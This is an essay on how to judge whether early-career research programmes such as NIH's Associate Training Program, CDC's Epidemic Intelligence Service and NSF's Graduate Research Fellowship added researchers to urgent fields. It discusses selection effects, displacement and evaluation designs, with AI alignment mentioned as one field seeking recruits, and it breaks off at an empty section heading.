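# Which talent programmes produced researchers for urgent new fields

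## What would show that a programme produced a researcher?

An early-career intervention is a fellowship, course, apprenticeship, scholarship or training grant meant to bring people into a field near the start of their working lives. Governments and foundations tend to start such programmes when a field becomes important faster than universities can supply people for it. The United States did so for physics and engineering after Sputnik and for computer security around 2000. Research funders did so for the analysis of genome data, and philanthropists are now doing so for AI alignment. Nearly all of these programmes have graduates, but it is much harder to establish whether those graduates include researchers the field would otherwise have lacked, and counting graduates is not enough to show it.

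### The kinds of programme

In a research apprenticeship, a newcomer learns by doing research with an experienced scientist, usually for a year or more. One well-studied case is the Associate Training Program at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the subject of Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness's *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*.

An individual fellowship pays a named person, who applies with a project and a supervisor. A training grant pays a university department, which picks the trainees. NIH uses both. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, put federal spending on the two at about $751 million in 2008, for 16,370 students and postdoctoral researchers. Only 1,487 of them held the agency's competitive postdoctoral fellowship, the F32, at roughly $49,000 an award. An evaluator can compare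 fellowship winners with the scored applicants who lost, but a department choosing among its own students often keeps no list of those it passed over.

A scholarship with a service obligation pays for a degree on condition that the student then works for a set period in a specified kind of job. In CyberCorps, the US government's cybersecurity scholarship, that period equals the length of the scholarship, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), an audit for Congress.

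Conversion training is shorter, typically weeks or months, and moves people who already have a skill, such as programmers or physicists, into an adjacent field. Funding for teaching capacity pays for lecturers, courses and equipment. Its effects are the hardest to trace because they come later, through students the funder never selects.

### Four fields that wanted people quickly

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and many American politicians took it as proof that the country was short of scientists and engineers. The next year Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and graduate fellowships. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the armed services and the new space agency NASA paid for much of the research that students trained on.

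In 1997, GAO put the security of federal information systems on its list of high-risk areas, citing a shortage of staff with the technical expertise to run the controls. The White House set up CyberCorps, a cybersecurity scholarship programme, in 2000. NSF runs it with the government's personnel office and the Department of Homeland Security, and by 2022 had reported about $621 million in scholarships to some 4,700 people. The programme's stated purpose was to supply government employees, which it could do without producing many researchers.

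Bioinformatics, the use of computing to analyse biological data, became urgent with the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990. Sequencing machines produced data faster than biologists could interpret it, and few people knew both biology and computing. NIH, the US Department of Energy and Britain's Wellcome Trust funded much of the project, and public agencies and foundations then began to fund training too.

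Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Many people in the field expect AI to match or exceed people at most important work within a few years, so they want new researchers sooner than a doctorate would allow. Philanthropic funders pay for most of the training, which largely takes place in programmes of under six months. A recent audit of 17 such programmes found no published comparison group for any of them.

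### Enrolled, placed, retained, productive, training others

A programme can count its people at five points: when they enrol, when they take a job in the field, when they are still doing research years later, when that research turns out to be good, and when they begin to train others. The early counts arrive first and are the easiest to collect, so they tend to be used in place of the later ones.

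Retention in the field after any service obligation ends is better evidence that a programme produced researchers than enrolment or placement. Enrolment figures, such as the 4,700 CyberCorps scholarships, show how many students NSF paid for but not where they went afterwards. The placement rate, the share of graduates who take a job in the target field, is more informative, but a service obligation inflates it for as long as the obligation lasts. A graduate who owes the government two years of work may be working there only to fulfil a contract. There is no reliable figure for how many CyberCorps graduates stay after their obligation ends, because GAO found that only 32 to 50 percent of recipients answered the surveys meant to supply it.

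Retention also depends on what an evaluator counts as research. Heggeness and colleagues define an independent career as applying for or receiving an R01, NIH's main grant for scientists who lead their own projects, or an equivalent grant. They acknowledge that good researchers work outside that system, but under their definition a former fellow who runs a productive laboratory at a drug company still counts as a loss.

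Measures of who stays and who does good work can even give opposite results. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed junior scientists who had applied for R01 grants, 561 who scored just above the funding line and 623 who scored just below it. After one narrow rejection, an applicant had a 12.6 percent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years. Yet among those who remained, 16.1 percent of the narrowly rejected applicants' papers in the first five years reached the most-cited 5 percent of their field, compared with 13.3 percent for those who were narrowly funded.

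To test whether the rejected group did better only because rejection had driven out its weaker scientists, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had shrunk equally. The rejected group still came out ahead. The result may not carry over to students, because these scientists were already running their own projects, but it does mean that an evaluator can't assume retention measures quality.

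The final measure is how many researchers someone goes on to train. Some productive researchers train no one, because they work alone or for employers that take no students. Training others may matter most in a young field, since it determines whether the field can grow without further outside money, but it takes decades to observe. Azoulay and colleagues are unusual in having measured it, and they report that the NIH trainees went on to mentor more people who became successful researchers.

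### What would have happened anyway

These counts all describe people who went through a programme. To learn what the programme caused, an evaluator needs to know what those people would have done without it, and who would have filled the same jobs.

Without a given programme, a researcher would seldom have been idle. Heggeness and colleagues list what people do after failing to win a postdoctoral fellowship. Some work under a mentor's research grant or a departmental training grant, some apply to a foundation or try again, and some leave academic research. Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, found modest effects for NIH grants. Their partial explanation is that where several funders compete to support good researchers, someone who is refused one grant may get another.

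Selection makes it even harder to tell whether a programme produced a researcher, because the programme may pick people who would have done well anyway. The resulting difference in outcomes is called a selection effect. NIH reviewers, for example, score fellowship applicants on their academic record, publications, references, proposed project and supervisor, all of which should predict a research career with or without the funding. Better selection therefore makes a programme's alumni look more impressive, but makes their success weaker evidence that the training worked.

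A programme can also cause displacement, which occurs when a participant takes a post that an equally good person would otherwise have filled. (*The Green Book 2026 (2026)*, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, uses the same word when losses in nearby areas offset gains in the target area.) Ordinary evaluations miss displacement because the person who would have got the job is usually not in the data.

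In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested whether helping some job seekers makes it harder for others to find work. They studied a French scheme for young, educated job seekers. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers would get help (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all), and then which individuals would get it. They could then compare people who got no help in areas where many others did with people in areas where nobody did.

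After eight months, people assigned to the job-search programme were more likely to hold a stable job. But the gain faded, and it came partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help, especially in weak labour markets and where they competed mainly with other educated workers. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the scheme had very little net benefit. Job-search help adds few skills, so displacement from research training could well be lower. But a field with many applicants for each post looks like the markets where displacement was worst.

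Selection and displacement fit into one line of arithmetic:

net added researchers = N × (p1 − p0) × (1 − d)

The number of researchers a programme adds to a field is N × (p1 − p0) × (1 − d), where N is the number of trainees, p1 is the share who enter the field with the programme, p0 is the share who would have entered without it, and d is the share of the additional entrants who displace someone. In an invented example, 80 of 100 trainees enter the field, but 57 would have entered anyway, so the programme brought in 23 people. If 30 percent of those 23 took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled, the field gained 100 × 0.23 × 0.70, or about 16 researchers, rather than the 80 that the programme's brochure would report.

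At an invented cost of $50,000 a place, the programme spends $62,500 per placement and about $311,000 per added researcher. The gain depends mostly on two numbers that nobody observes directly. If the 80 percent stays the same and p0 rises from 57 to 70 percent, the gain falls from 16 to 7. If p0 drops to 30 percent, as it might if a programme recruited people who had barely heard of the field, the gain rises to 35.

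The value of d depends largely on absorption capacity, the number of newcomers that employers and supervisors can take on and use well. If posts are unfilled because there are too few candidates, d is close to zero. If the number of posts is fixed and there are plenty of good applicants, d approaches one, and even excellent training adds almost no researchers.

The formula counts researchers, so it leaves out any improvement a programme makes to the work of people who would have been researchers anyway. The result also depends on when the evaluator counts, because a course that brings someone into a field two years sooner than they would otherwise have entered adds a researcher after one year but not after five.

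### How studies estimate the difference

The main designs differ in how they estimate p0. *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*, which the British centre What Works Growth uses to sift evaluations of economic policy, runs from 1 for simple comparisons to 5 for randomised trials.

When a programme has more suitable applicants than places, it can choose participants by lottery. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) reports on a two-day mentoring workshop that chose participants this way for six cohorts between 2004 and 2014. The organisers removed unsuitable applications, grouped the rest by research area and drew names within each group. Four to fourteen years later, the workshop had raised participants' chance of holding a tenured or tenure-track job by 10.7 percentage points.

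Because chance decided who attended, ambition and talent should be about equal in both groups. But many of the women who lost the draw reapplied, and some got in, so Ginther and colleagues had to base their estimates on the original draw. A lottery of this kind also can't detect displacement. University departments have a limited number of tenured posts, and if a participant wins one that would otherwise have gone to a woman in the control group, the measured gap widens even though the profession has no more tenured members than before.

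Many programmes score applicants and admit those above a cutoff. An evaluator can then use regression discontinuity, which means plotting later outcomes against the score and fitting a line on each side of the cutoff. The jump between the lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect of admission. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used this method on applications from 1980 to 2000 and found that a fellowship led to about one extra publication over five years, a 20 percent increase.

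The discontinuity method requires the score to drive the funding decision, and Heggeness and colleagues dispute that it did for this fellowship. After reviewers scored the applications, NIH staff weighed the best ones against their institute's priorities, and could reject some and fund lower-scoring ones instead. Heggeness and colleagues judged the design unsuitable, so they compared fellows with similar unsuccessful applicants and still found a positive effect on later grants. Jacob and Lefgren's ordinary regressions had also agreed with their discontinuity estimate. These results support the direction of the effect more than its exact size, since staff may have acted on things that neither the scores nor the other records captured.

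Even a clear jump in outcomes at the cutoff measures a programme's effect only on applicants who scored near it. *Extrapolating Away from the Cutoff in Regression Discontinuity Designs (2023)* shows formally that, without further assumptions, the design provides little information about applicants who scored far from the cutoff. In research training, the strongest applicants may produce most of a programme's value, or they may have needed it least, and we can't tell which from the jump at the cutoff.

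A simpler version, the **near-miss comparison**, compares people who were just admitted with people who were just rejected, without fitting lines through their scores. It suits small programmes, and it is better than a comparison with outsiders because both groups wanted to join and the same selectors judged them. If the comparison covers a wide range of scores, some difference in ability remains between the groups.

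Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With 50 people in each group and the invented rates of 80 and 57 percent, the 95 percent margin of error on the 23-point gap is about 18 points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 points.

Rejection can itself change what applicants go on to do. Wang and colleagues found that applicants who narrowly missed out left more often, and wrote better papers if they stayed, apparently in part because of the setback. Comparing admitted with rejected applicants therefore doesn't quite show what would have happened without the programme.

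If no list of rejected applicants is available, an evaluator can reweight another group to resemble the participants. Suppose half the participants had published before they joined, but only a tenth of the comparison group had. Each published member of the comparison group would then get a weight of 5, and each unpublished member a weight of about 0.56. This corrects for the difference in publication, but not for differences in determination or anything else that nobody recorded.

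Economists have tested how much the choice of comparison group matters. In 1986 Robert LaLonde took a randomised trial of job training and replaced its control group with people from national surveys, to see whether he would get the same result. The trial had shown that training raised men's annual earnings by $886, but the survey comparisons often showed large losses. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed the data with modern techniques. Once they restricted the comparison to people who resembled the trainees, the techniques gave similar estimates.

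They then ran a placebo test, estimating the "effect" of training on earnings from before the training began. The estimate should have been zero, but generally it was not. So the agreement among methods did not show that the methods had removed the hidden differences. An evaluator of a research programme could run the same check on papers that participants wrote before they applied.

**Tracking graduates** gives an estimate of p1 but not of p0, and even the p1 estimate is unreliable when few people reply. If 40 percent of alumni answer a survey and 80 percent of those are in the field, the true share could be anywhere from 32 to 92 percent. Public records such as publications and staff pages narrow the range, but they miss work that isn't public.

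The easiest way to estimate p0 is to ask participants what they would have done without the programme. What Works Growth's *Quick-scoring guide for the Maryland Scientific Method Scale* gives such answers no score, and the evidence supports this. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2020) compared trainees' opinions of a US job-training programme with estimates from a randomised trial of it and found the two unrelated. The opinions did correlate with how much service trainees had received and how well they were doing afterwards, which suggests that they were inferring the programme's effect from their own success.

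McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, asked winners of a business-plan competition, who received $50,000 on average, how their firms would have fared without the prize. They overestimated how much it had helped their firms to survive and grow. These winners were not researchers, who may be better judges of their own careers. But fellowship alumni must also imagine what would have happened if they had been rejected, and they will often feel some gratitude towards the people asking.

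## Can two years of research training change a whole career?

Anthony Fauci, who later directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said that NIH's Associate Training Program had made his career. Without it, he thought, he would have been practising medicine in Manhattan. Successful alumni are poor judges of whether a programme made their careers, but Azoulay and colleagues compared the programme's trainees with men NIH had interviewed who did not attend. Their estimates imply that roughly 15 of every 100 trainees went into research because of the programme, and that another 54 would have done so anyway.

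### Military service in a laboratory

The programme began in 1953 with about 15 medical graduates. They spent two years, or three if they extended, doing research under NIH scientists in Bethesda, Maryland, usually after part of their hospital training. Some worked mainly in the laboratory, and others split their time between it and NIH's research hospital. The programme aimed to teach them how to do research, so supervisors encouraged them to choose their own problems, and NIH ran evening courses in basic science.

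The draft also gave young doctors a more pressing reason to apply. Since 1950, US law had allowed the armed forces to call up doctors separately from other men, and by the late 1960s they were drafting about 6,000 of the 9,000 who graduated each year. NIH's trainees served as officers of the Public Health Service, and this counted as military service. In 1963, about a fifth of the men graduating from American medical schools applied, 1,464 in all, and NIH took 53. By 1971 the share applying may have been close to four-fifths, although that figure rests on people's recollections. Even at its peak in 1973, the programme had only 229 trainees.

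### The cards in the National Archives

For a long time, nobody knew what had happened to the unsuccessful applicants. In 2011 Khot and colleagues found that the programme's alumni were twice as likely to have chaired a department as a random sample of medical school faculty. But everyone in that sample was already an academic, so the comparison couldn't show whether NIH had drawn people into research.

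In 2015 NIH's archivist, Barbara Harkins, found boxes of index cards in the National Archives. The cards, which researchers had thought NIH had destroyed, listed applicants who were interviewed but not accepted. Azoulay and colleagues combined them with the cards of successful applicants to get a sample of 3,075 men interviewed between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. They left out 33 women and 22 graduates of foreign medical schools, whose reasons for applying may have been different. They traced the men's careers up to 2017 through licensing records, CVs, obituaries and web searches, and lost track of only 13. The youngest man in the sample was 65 by then, so they could observe nearly whole careers.

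All of these men had passed a first screening on paper and came to Bethesda to find a laboratory that would take them. The study therefore resembles a near-miss comparison, but without scores. No interview notes survive, so we can't tell which of the unsuccessful men came close.

The men who attended already had stronger records than those who did not. They had published an average of 1.0 papers before applying, compared with 0.6 for the non-attendees, and 38 percent belonged to the medical students' honour society, compared with 26 percent. Fourteen percent had trained at Harvard, about twice the share among non-attendees.

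Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this by reweighting the men. They estimated each man's chance of attending from his publications, medical school, planned hospital and other details on his card, then gave more weight to those who attended despite a low chance or didn't attend despite a high one. For example, a non-attendee with an 80 percent chance of attending counts four times as much as one with a 20 percent chance. After reweighting, the two groups had almost the same average record. For outcomes that build up over a career, such as publications, they added a second set of weights to account for men who left research early for jobs where they weren't expected to publish.

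### What the two groups went on to do

The first two columns of figures below are raw averages. The last column gives the estimated effect of attending, after reweighting.

| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research job straight after training | 69% | 46% | +17 points |
| Research job at the end of the career | 52% | 30% | +19 points |
| Publications after training | 77.8 | 37.3 | +64% |
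| Citations to those publications | 5,131 | 1,988 | +78% |
| Money from R01 grants (2015 dollars) | $3.1 million | $1.2 million | +67% |
| Own trainees who later won R01 grants | 0.76 | 0.21 | +62% |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | +2.5 points |

Research jobs here include those in industry but not purely clinical university posts, so a former trainee who ran a drug company's laboratory counts as a success. The research elite are people who won a Nobel Prize or one of a few other major honours. Seven attendees and no non-attendees won a Nobel Prize.

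Reweighting removed between a quarter and a half of the gap on most measures of research output, but less of the gap in career choice. The 17-point effect on first jobs is an average over all applicants, and the estimate for the men who attended is 15 points. Azoulay and colleagues say attendees were twice as likely to choose research, which is true of the odds but not of the percentages. They estimate that about 54 percent of attendees would have gone into research without the programme, and 69 percent did with it.

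Across all 1,929 attendees, 15 points comes to about 295 additional researchers over eleven years of applications. NIH has not published the programme's cost, but Azoulay and colleagues use a ballpark figure of $100,000 a year per trainee, in 2019 dollars. At that rate, two years of training would cost $200,000 per trainee, or about $1.3 million per additional researcher. This leaves out any improvement in the work of the other 54, which could well be worth more than the extra recruits.

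The share of attendees in research jobs fell from 69 percent after training to 52 percent in their last job. The non-attendees' share fell from 46 to 30 percent, so the gap hardly changed in over thirty years. If NIH had only brought forward the careers of men who would have become researchers a little later anyway, the non-attendees should have caught up.

The gap in publications opened mainly in the third to fifth years after medical school, when most attendees were at NIH. Almost anyone who spends two years in a productive laboratory will get his name on some papers, so the fact that the gap persisted after the men left is stronger evidence that the training changed their careers. Azoulay and colleagues estimated the effect separately for successive career periods and found it positive in each, with no clear decline.

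### The kind of research they did, and the people they trained

The programme also seems to have changed what its trainees worked on. Azoulay and colleagues sorted papers by the subject terms that National Library of Medicine staff assign, and called a paper translational if it concerned a disease and also used laboratory methods. Joseph Goldstein and Michael Brown, two former trainees, did work of this kind. They saw patients with inherited high cholesterol at NIH's hospital, and later traced the condition in the laboratory to missing receptors on cells. The discovery led to statins and won them a Nobel Prize.

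Among the 2,584 men who published at least once after training, attending the programme raised the number of basic science papers by about 120 percent and the numbers of translational papers and clinical trials by about 54 percent each. For other clinical papers, the estimated increase was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

Azoulay and colleagues think selection can hardly explain this pattern, because interviewers could hardly have spotted a talent for translational research in men who had done almost none. That seems right for translational work. But the largest effect was on basic science, and interviewers who were recruiting for their own laboratories might well have noticed which applicants liked the idea of laboratory work.

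Azoulay and colleagues identified the applicants' trainees by looking for junior first authors on papers where an applicant was the last author. In biomedicine, the last author is usually the head of the laboratory. They then checked which of those juniors later won an R01 grant. The raw gap between applicants who entered the programme and those who did not is more than threefold. The adjusted effect is 62 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 6 percent to nearly 150 percent. With a simpler set of weights, the estimate drops to 35 percent and is no longer statistically significant. The programme probably added to the next generation of researchers, but these estimates are too imprecise to show by how much.

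### Training or selection?

The NIH scientists who interviewed these men were trying to pick future researchers, so admission was not random. Reweighting corrects only for the information recorded on the cards. The close match between the two groups after reweighting is not independent evidence that they were comparable, because Azoulay and colleagues built the weights to produce it.

So a lot depends on how much the interviewers could learn that isn't on the cards. People who took part in the selection remembered it as very hard, because few applicants had done any research. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought his literature degree had got him in, because his interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. Psychologists have also found that unstructured interviews add little to what is on a CV. In 1979 the Texas legislature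 forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more students, all of whom it had rejected after interviews. They did as well as their classmates through at least their first year of postgraduate training.

The Houston students are evidence about ability, but the more worrying difference here is in motivation. It's difficult to tell in a half-hour interview whether a 26-year-old will make discoveries, but much easier to tell whether he wants to spend his life in a laboratory. Attendees had applied to 3.9 of NIH's institutes on average and non-attendees to 2.9, which suggests that the attendees were keener. The weights adjust for the number of institutes, but not for anything else a keen applicant might have said in the interview.

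Azoulay and colleagues tested their result in several ways and found that the effect stayed positive, though its size depended a good deal on the method. Among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, about whom the interviewers had the least information, the effect on later publications was at least as large. They also calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter about 1.7 times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole effect on publications. When they dropped the applicants with the most extreme weights, the effect fell from 64 to 46 percent. When they instead matched men from the same medical school and year with similar early publications, it rose to 92 percent.

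The evidence is also much better for some years than others. For 1965 to 1969 there are 959 attendees but only 78 non-attendees, so the comparison depends mostly on a few dozen careers. The years 1970 to 1972 are the most informative, with 690 attendees and 880 non-attendees. The estimates for those years are 17 points for research jobs and 77 percent for publications.

Many of the non-attendees got research training somewhere else. Attending NIH took at least two years but lengthened a man's total training by only about six months, so it mostly replaced other training. The study therefore compares NIH with a mixture of university fellowships, hospital posts and other government service. A comparison with no research training at all would probably have shown a larger effect. When Azoulay and colleagues removed the 218 non-attendees who had gone straight from residency into a job, attendees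 still published 48 percent more than the remaining non-attendees.

Something about NIH in particular seems to have mattered, but it is unclear what. Men who stayed for three years published 106 percent more than non-attendees, and men who stayed for two published 49 percent more. This could mean that more training does more good, or that supervisors kept the best people. Only 12 men left within a year, far too few to show what a shorter stay would have done. This makes the results less useful for fields such as AI alignment, where most programmes last under six months.

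The study can't measure displacement either, since attendees and non-attendees competed for the same university posts and NIH grants. Displacement from jobs was probably modest, because medical schools more than doubled their faculty between 1975 and 2005. Displacement from grants is more of a concern, because NIH had a limited budget.

### What the draft did

The military draft helped the programme by bringing in people who would not otherwise have applied. A research fellowship normally attracts people who already want to do research, whose careers it is least able to change. During the Vietnam War, NIH could choose from a large share of each year's medical graduates, including many who had planned to go into practice. A former NIH director who had helped choose trainees said the programme would never have been so popular without the draft.

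After the Paris Peace Accords of 1973, which effectively ended the draft, applications fell sharply. NIH failed to fill its places the following year, and by 1976 it had 108 trainees, less than half the peak number. NIH still had its laboratories and its reputation, so avoiding military service must have been the main motive for many of the earlier applicants.

The men who applied between 1973 and 1975, as the draft was ending, are the study's closest match to ordinary volunteers for an ordinary programme. There are only 468 of them. Attending still raised their chance of a research job by about 13 percentage points. But the estimated gain in publications was just 15 percent, and the true effect could be anywhere from a moderate loss to a 60 percent gain. Azoulay and colleagues think the most likely reason for the smaller effect is that good research training was by then available elsewhere,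 so the men who missed out on NIH lost less.

Only one of the 3,075 applicants seems to have served in the Vietnam theatre, so fighting there does not explain why non-attendees fell behind. Azoulay and colleagues could not use the draft lottery as a natural experiment, though economists have done so for other men. Doctors had already used up their student deferments and were liable for service whatever their lottery number, and having a number called did not predict who went to NIH.

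The draft may also have helped by keeping trainees from leaving early. A trainee who disliked research in his first few months could not leave to open a practice, because he still owed the government his service. Ordinary fellowships don't oblige people to stay, and some of the NIH trainees who chose research careers may have needed the second year to decide on one.

### The Epidemic Intelligence Service

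Some of the men who applied to NIH served instead at the Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Azoulay and colleagues count them as non-attendees. CDC had its own two-year programme, the Epidemic Intelligence Service, which trains people to investigate disease outbreaks.

Langmuir, who founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service, recalled in his 1980 memoir, *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control*, that he spent his first year as chief epidemiologist, from 1949, looking for qualified staff and found two young doctors with no training. He proposed to train people himself but couldn't get the money. According to Hamilton's *The Epidemic Intelligence Service* (2006), Congress paid for the programme only after Langmuir argued instead that the country needed epidemiologists who could detect a secret biological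 attack.

Recruits came because of the draft. The Korean War began in June 1950, and in one week that September Langmuir received a series of applications from doctors who expected to be called up. The first class, of 22 physicians and a sanitary engineer, started in July 1951. After a short course, officers went to CDC offices, state health departments or universities, and all had to be ready to leave for an outbreak at any time.

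The programme was useful before any of its officers had gone on to long careers. In April 1955, days after the first polio vaccine came into use, a vaccinated baby in Chicago developed the disease. CDC assigned all 43 of its officers, 32 of them in their first year, to polio surveillance. By Hamilton's account, they identified one manufacturer, the Cutter company, as the likely source less than two weeks after the first report. An evaluation that looked only at the officers' later careers would miss this kind of work, which can be a large part of an apprenticeship's value.

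There is much less evidence that the programme changed careers. Langmuir listed the jobs of 979 former officers who had joined by 1977. About 30 percent were in private practice or business, 28 percent worked full-time at universities, 21 percent worked for the federal government and 6 percent for state or local health departments. Most of the rest worked for other health agencies or were still in training. He declined to calculate a success rate, partly because he couldn't know how many officers had decided on public health before they joined.

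His own account of recruitment supports that caution. Candidates learned in advance that they would have little chance to practise clinical medicine for two years and could not negotiate where they would live, and many chose the armed forces instead. He thought those who stayed were adventurous and at least open to a career in epidemiology. A programme that puts off everyone else in this way will have impressive alumni regardless of what it teaches them.

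Unlike NIH's programme, the Epidemic Intelligence Service did not shrink much when the draft ended. It took in 461 officers in the 1960s and 412 in the 1970s, and the number of physicians fell only from 391 to 384. Langmuir says former officers had become its best recruiters, which may be part of the reason. It still has far more applicants than places. CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) reports 340 applicants for the 47 places in the class of 2025, and a total of 4,175 alumni.

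CDC has evaluated the programme several times since, but has not followed a group of unsuccessful applicants for comparison. Moolenaar and Thacker (2004), in *Evaluation of field training in the epidemic intelligence service*, looked at the 430 officers who completed it in the classes of 1991 to 1996. Of the 117 based in state or local health departments, 27 percent took their first job in such a department, compared with 7 percent of the officers based at headquarters. The placements may have steered officers towards a neglected type of employer, but in Langmuir's time officers stated their preferences before CDC assigned them. If that was still the practice, some of those who went to state departments had already wanted to work there.

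In *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles*, Winquist and colleagues (2022) listed everyone who had held one of five kinds of leadership post, mostly between 2000 and 2016, and found that 185 of the 353 people were alumni of the Service. The share ranged from 4 of 12 CDC directors and 61 of 175 state epidemiologists to 70 of 78 Career Epidemiology Field Officers, whom CDC places in health departments around the country.

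These figures show that the programme is a common route to the top of American public health. They don't give the share of alumni who get there, because So and colleagues had no career histories for the other alumni. Without the programme, other people would have filled nearly all of these jobs, since every state would still have had an epidemiologist and CDC would still have had a director. The programme's value here therefore depends on whether alumni do the jobs better than those people would have, which can't be measured by counting job titles.

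CDC also says that about 90 percent of graduates continue in public health, far more than one would expect from Langmuir's table, but the two figures measure different things. His 979 officers included many who had left long before and many who had joined under threat of the draft. Today's officers are volunteers, and most are scientists, vets or nurses rather than physicians with a private practice to go to. One would expect people so committed at the start to stay in public health at a high rate even if the two years changed nobody's plans.

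### A later NIH programme, and the case for a lottery

From 1997 to 2012, when there was no military draft, NIH's Clinical Research Training Program offered medical and dental students a shorter apprenticeship, a year of supervised research in Bethesda. It accepted 340 of 1,300 applicants. CenterWatch's *Study*, a trade-press report on an evaluation by NIH staff, gives results for the 130 alumni who had finished all their clinical training by 2014 and answered a survey. About 65 percent were doing some research, and 35 percent spent more than a quarter of their time on it.

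Only five people failed to reply, but there is no figure for the 960 or so applicants who were turned down, and "some research" is a low bar for people who had given up a year of medical school to do it. In the earlier programme, 46 percent of the men who did not attend went into research jobs anyway, and many of them had applied because of a war. Students applied to the later programme without that pressure, so they may have been even more likely to end up in research without attending.

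Other evaluations have used non-random comparison groups. *BUILDing pathways to health-related research careers in biomedical and behavioral sciences* (Arruda, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared undergraduates from an NIH-funded research programme at a university in Southern California with matched students who had not taken part, following both groups for up to six years after graduation. Like reweighting, this matching can't allow for how keen the students were on research. *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* (Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues, 2015) compared 119 alumni of a postdoctoral fellowship with 85 unsuccessful applicants, but it included only people who had finished postdoctoral training, so it misses anyone who gave up on research after being rejected.

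Choosing participants by lottery would remove the doubt about motivation. The mentoring workshop for women economists described earlier shows that academics will accept a lottery. But the workshop lasted only two days and its participants were already assistant professors, so it provides little evidence on whether research training can turn a student or a young doctor into a researcher. Azoulay and colleagues find it odd that medical researchers, who otherwise rely on randomised trials, so rarely use them to decide how to train people. They suggest that programmes with more applicants than places should plan an evaluation from the start.

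Some programmes are large enough to test their effect by lottery. If 54 percent of suitable applicants would become researchers without training, and training raised this to 69 percent, as at NIH, a lottery would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Epidemic Intelligence Service would reach that number with four classes of its present size. The Clinical Research Training Program admitted more than twice as many people as it would have needed, and turned away more than enough to form a comparison group.

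## Does paying for a doctorate or a postdoc make more scientists?

Unlike NIH's Associate Training Program, most fellowships provide no training of their own. They pay the living costs of students and postdocs, who probably would have trained in the same place anyway. Comparisons with unsuccessful applicants suggest that this money helps a few more people finish a doctorate, and that recipients publish somewhat more. It seems to add very few researchers, perhaps one for every 100 fellows in the largest American scheme.

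### A fellowship and its runners-up

That scheme is NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, which began in 1952 and had made about 48,000 awards by 2012. At that time it paid each fellow $32,000 a year for three years, plus $12,000 a year to the university. About one in six applicants won a fellowship. People apply in their last year as undergraduates or early in graduate school, so nearly all of them have already decided to try research.

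Panels of scientists sort the applications into groups by quality. NSF gives fellowships to the top group and to part of the middle group. The rest of the middle group receive an honourable mention, which carries some prestige but no money. Evaluators can therefore compare funded and unfunded applicants whom the same reviewers rated about equally.

In 1993, Chapman and McCauley compared middle-ranked applicants who had applied for the fellowship between 1967 and 1976. In most fields, those who won it were more likely to finish a doctorate than those who did not win it.

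An evaluation of later fellows by Goldsmith, Presley and Cooley (2002) found that between 65 and 69 percent of middle-ranked fellows finished a doctorate within 11 years, depending on when they started, compared with 63 to 65 percent of the honourable mentions. Among top-ranked fellows, 72 to 75 percent finished. Both groups of fellows had the same funding, so the reviewers' rating of an applicant was associated with a bigger difference in completion than the money was. Fellows and their classmates both took about five and a half years to finish, although students and professors believed that the fellowship shortened the doctorate.

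*Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues, 2014) is the fullest evaluation. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 7,014 fellows and 3,199 applicants who received honourable mentions in the competitions of 1994 to 2011, with a response rate of 78 percent. It used only the middle group, reweighted, to estimate the fellowship's effect.

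Fellows were more likely to earn a doctorate within ten years, but those who finished did so no faster. Bartolone and colleagues conclude that the money prevented people from dropping out. They report an effect of 0.44, which they describe as a medium-sized standardised difference. It is more likely a change in log-odds, because one of their estimates for another yes-or-no outcome is about 12, far too large for a standardised difference. If so, an effect of 0.44 would raise a completion rate of 82 percent to about 88 percent.

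After graduate school, the fellows published more papers and won more grants than the honourable mentions, but were no more likely to have a job, or to have one related to their degree. The estimated effect on doing research as a main part of the job was positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Comparing fellows with scientists in general would have made the fellowship look much more effective. In *Employment and Professional Productivity of Graduate Research Fellowship Program Fellows (1994–2011)*, Le and Bartolone (2015) found that 81 percent of fellows with doctorates did research and development as a main part of their work, compared with 65 percent of similar American doctorate holders. Among all fellows and all honourable mentions, including those who had not finished their doctorates, the figures were 69 and 66 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. Fellows who finished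 took 5.95 years on average, compared with 6.69 for doctorate holders nationally, but they were no faster than the honourable mentions. In both cases, most or all of the apparent advantage was a selection effect.

### Did more of them become researchers?

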